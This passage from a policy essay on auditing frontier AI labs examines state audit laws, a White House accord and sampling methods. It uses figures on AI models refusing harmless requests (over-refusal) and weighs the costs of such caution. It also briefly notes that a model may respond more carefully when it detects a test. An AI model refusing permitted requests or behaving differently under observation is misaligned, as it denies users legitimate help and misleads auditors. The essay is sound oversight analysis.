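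That separates changes in the safeguards from changes in users' behavior, but it doesn't explain why the lab changed the safeguards. An investigation of the whole lab leaves no unaffected topics for comparison, whereas a planned audit can cover only some topics. If harmless refusals rise by 54,000 per million requests in 30 audited topics and by 40,000 in 30 unaudited ones, the audit added about 14,000 per million in the topics it covered. The other 40,000 might come from the audit's effect on the whole lab or from something unrelated.

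### Audit laws and the White House accord

No American law so far appears to require random sampling or a count of overcompliance. Illinois has gone furthest on audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the state's SB 315 makes leading labs publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and submit them to independent audits. The audits are annual and begin in 2028.

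Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, says it covers only compliance with the section on frameworks. Under that narrower reading, an auditor might have no duty to check whether a lab reported its incidents.

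According to Skadden, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors often test samples of transactions, so an Illinois auditor could choose to draw records at random. But a compliance audit looks for failures to meet requirements, so the lab in the example could pass as easily after refusing 66,000 harmless requests as after refusing 12,000.

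The Illinois audits measure a lab against its own framework, so a lab can remove a shortfall by promising less in the next year's framework, without changing what it does. An auditor who wants to compare two years should apply the same version of the framework to both.

The developer also hires the auditor. Payment can't depend on the results, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes, but a lab could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. When factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors, the auditors often reported false readings.

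California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". The law's text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) states that developers don't have to hire one, and it contains no rule on sampling or overcompliance.

The other law, AB 1405, makes auditors register with the state from 2029 if they audit controls that state law requires. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, a way to fix it, but it doesn't have to say where the lab did more than necessary. The report must also list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in access. This would help readers judge a sample by showing which records the auditor couldn't have drawn. The agency can also write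 regulations, which might include a sampling rule.

New York's RAISE Act originally included an audit requirement, but legislators dropped it during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a U.S. House bill from July whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation", and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes another federal bill that includes independent audits of frontier systems.

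Under the White House accord, each company voluntarily commits to having internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. As a result, one auditor could draw records at random while another examines whatever the company suggests, and nobody could compare their results.

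On December 3 the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The auditors could use the month between the two dates to take a first random sample of existing practice. Without one, it will be hard to tell later what the standards changed.

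### What labs and researchers have proposed

Some labs had promised outside checks before these laws and the accord. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the Emirati company G42 had committed to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that the lab held a meeting on refusals without checking any refusals, so it would be poor at detecting cosmetic compliance. OpenAI had promised outside tests of its safeguards and security controls, but no audit of whether it follows its framework.

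Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose much deeper audits, with access to confidential records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the first for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, including the fourth, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the lab.

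The proposal would let auditors randomly sample a lab's logs to find AI systems that nobody had assessed. It also calls for reviews after serious incidents. These reviews are useful for finding faults but poor for measuring what an audit achieves, because a bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even without an audit. A lab could keep the results of the random samples separate from those of the incident reviews.

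Auditors who work inside a lab could draw samples all year round. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that such auditors test whether researchers understand the work that AI systems do for them. An auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the lab trains a model, and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. If they failed, development that depends on that work would stop until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its authority to release anything.

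Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some of this work at random or by stratified sampling (drawing separately within categories). That is closer to the within-lab lottery than any of the laws. They also expect the audits to make staff check their work more carefully in general. A lab could test this by starting the audits with a random half of its teams.

But the grades measure only whether people understand too little. A team that fears failing might spend days rehearsing explanations of harmless code, or give up a useful AI tool. To measure this excess, auditors would also have to record how long teams prepare and what work they abandon, and compare teams picked in the lottery with teams that were not.

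### When reviewers can't agree

Many sensitive requests have no obviously right answer. The same question about how a virus spreads could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Reviewers who can't tell which can still check whether the lab's written policy permits the answer.

Reviewers will still disagree about some requests, so the result will be a range, as in the example of the closed bank accounts. Suppose all reviewers call 25% of the refused requests harmless before the investigation and disagree about another 5%. Afterwards, they all call 50% harmless and disagree about another 16%. The number of harmless requests refused was between 10,000 and 12,000 before and between 50,000 and 66,000 after. It therefore rose by between 38,000 and 56,000, a range precise enough to show a large rise in excess refusals.

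Release decisions are harder to audit, because a lab may never have said what test result would be good enough. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that commentators have also questioned the clarity of the White House accord's controls. A lab can make its decisions auditable by writing down the passing result before it runs the tests. If it then holds back a model that passed, it has done more than its own rule required, and the auditor can ask why.

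### Keeping the records confidential

The logs contain private conversations, trade secrets and sometimes dangerous instructions. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. The public gets much less, since a developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

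A lab could publish a short summary with the number of records the auditor drew and from what total, how many had a shortfall, how many had an excess, and the margins of error. For most records, this would reveal little about how the safeguards work. The law should require both the shortfall and excess counts, because a lab that wants lighter regulation has a reason to publish only the excess.

Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the lab's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A second group with the same access could repeat a random share of the reviews.

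### Good behaviour during the audit

Staff who know that an auditor is coming can tidy up beforehand, and a model may respond more carefully than usual if it detects a test. Auditors can avoid much of this by sampling past records, because the model's answers in them were to requests that didn't come from an auditor.

The lab could still alter the records before handing them over. *OVIG* (2026) describes a safeguard for training runs in which the lab first posts a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that would expose later changes to the evidence. After that, a public source of randomness determines which stretches of training the checkers will repeat. The lab can't prepare those stretches specially, because nobody knows which they are until the evidence is fixed.

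The chance of picking a faulty stretch also depends on how many stretches the checkers repeat and how many are faulty. If they repeat 50 out of 1,000 and ten are faulty, they have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If only one is faulty, the chance is 5%.

A commitment protects only what the lab recorded. Staff can discuss a risky decision in person or run an experiment on a system that keeps no logs. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits at the lower assurance levels can't reliably detect this kind of concealment. Auditors would need other evidence, such as electricity use or reports from whistleblowers, to learn whether the list they sample from is complete.

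### Disasters too rare to sample

The Illinois law is about catastrophic risks, where a model could contribute to mass casualties or huge property damage, for instance by helping someone build a weapon. A random sample will almost certainly contain no such event. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 900,000 answers and find none that could lead to a disaster, all 900,000 could still include as many as about 270. If there is exactly one, the reviewers have about a 1% chance of drawing it. Labs therefore still need people to search for the worst failures by trying to provoke them.

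The possibility of disaster can also justify a very wide safety margin. Suppose each refusal of a harmless request costs a user $2, so the additional 54,000 refusals cost $108,000. If one in ten million harmful answers leads to a disaster that costs $100 billion, avoiding 6,000 of them prevents an expected $60 million of damage, far more than the refusals cost. If the chance is one in 100 billion, the expected saving is only $6,000. The break-even chance is about one in 5.6 billion, and no feasible sample could show whether the true chance is higher or lower.

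A lab may also never pay for most of the damage from a disaster, because nobody traces it to the lab's model or because the cost exceeds what the company is worth. A wider compliance margin than the lab would choose can then be right for society.

But caution can also increase the risk of disaster. A model that refuses virology questions turns away people working on vaccines, and one that refuses questions about software vulnerabilities hinders the people who fix them. Reviewers should therefore record, for each refusal of a harmless request, what the refusal might have guarded against and who was likely to need the answer.

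With those records, a lab can find out which part of its margin protects against serious harm. In the example, suppose that virology and hacking account for 20,000 of the 54,000 additional refusals of harmless requests and 5,800 of the 6,000 harmful answers avoided. The other 34,000 refusals are in topics such as school biology and routine programming, where the new safeguards stopped only 200 harmful answers. If reviewers find that none of those 200 could have contributed to a catastrophe, the lab could go back to the old safeguards in these topics and keep the new ones for virology and hacking.
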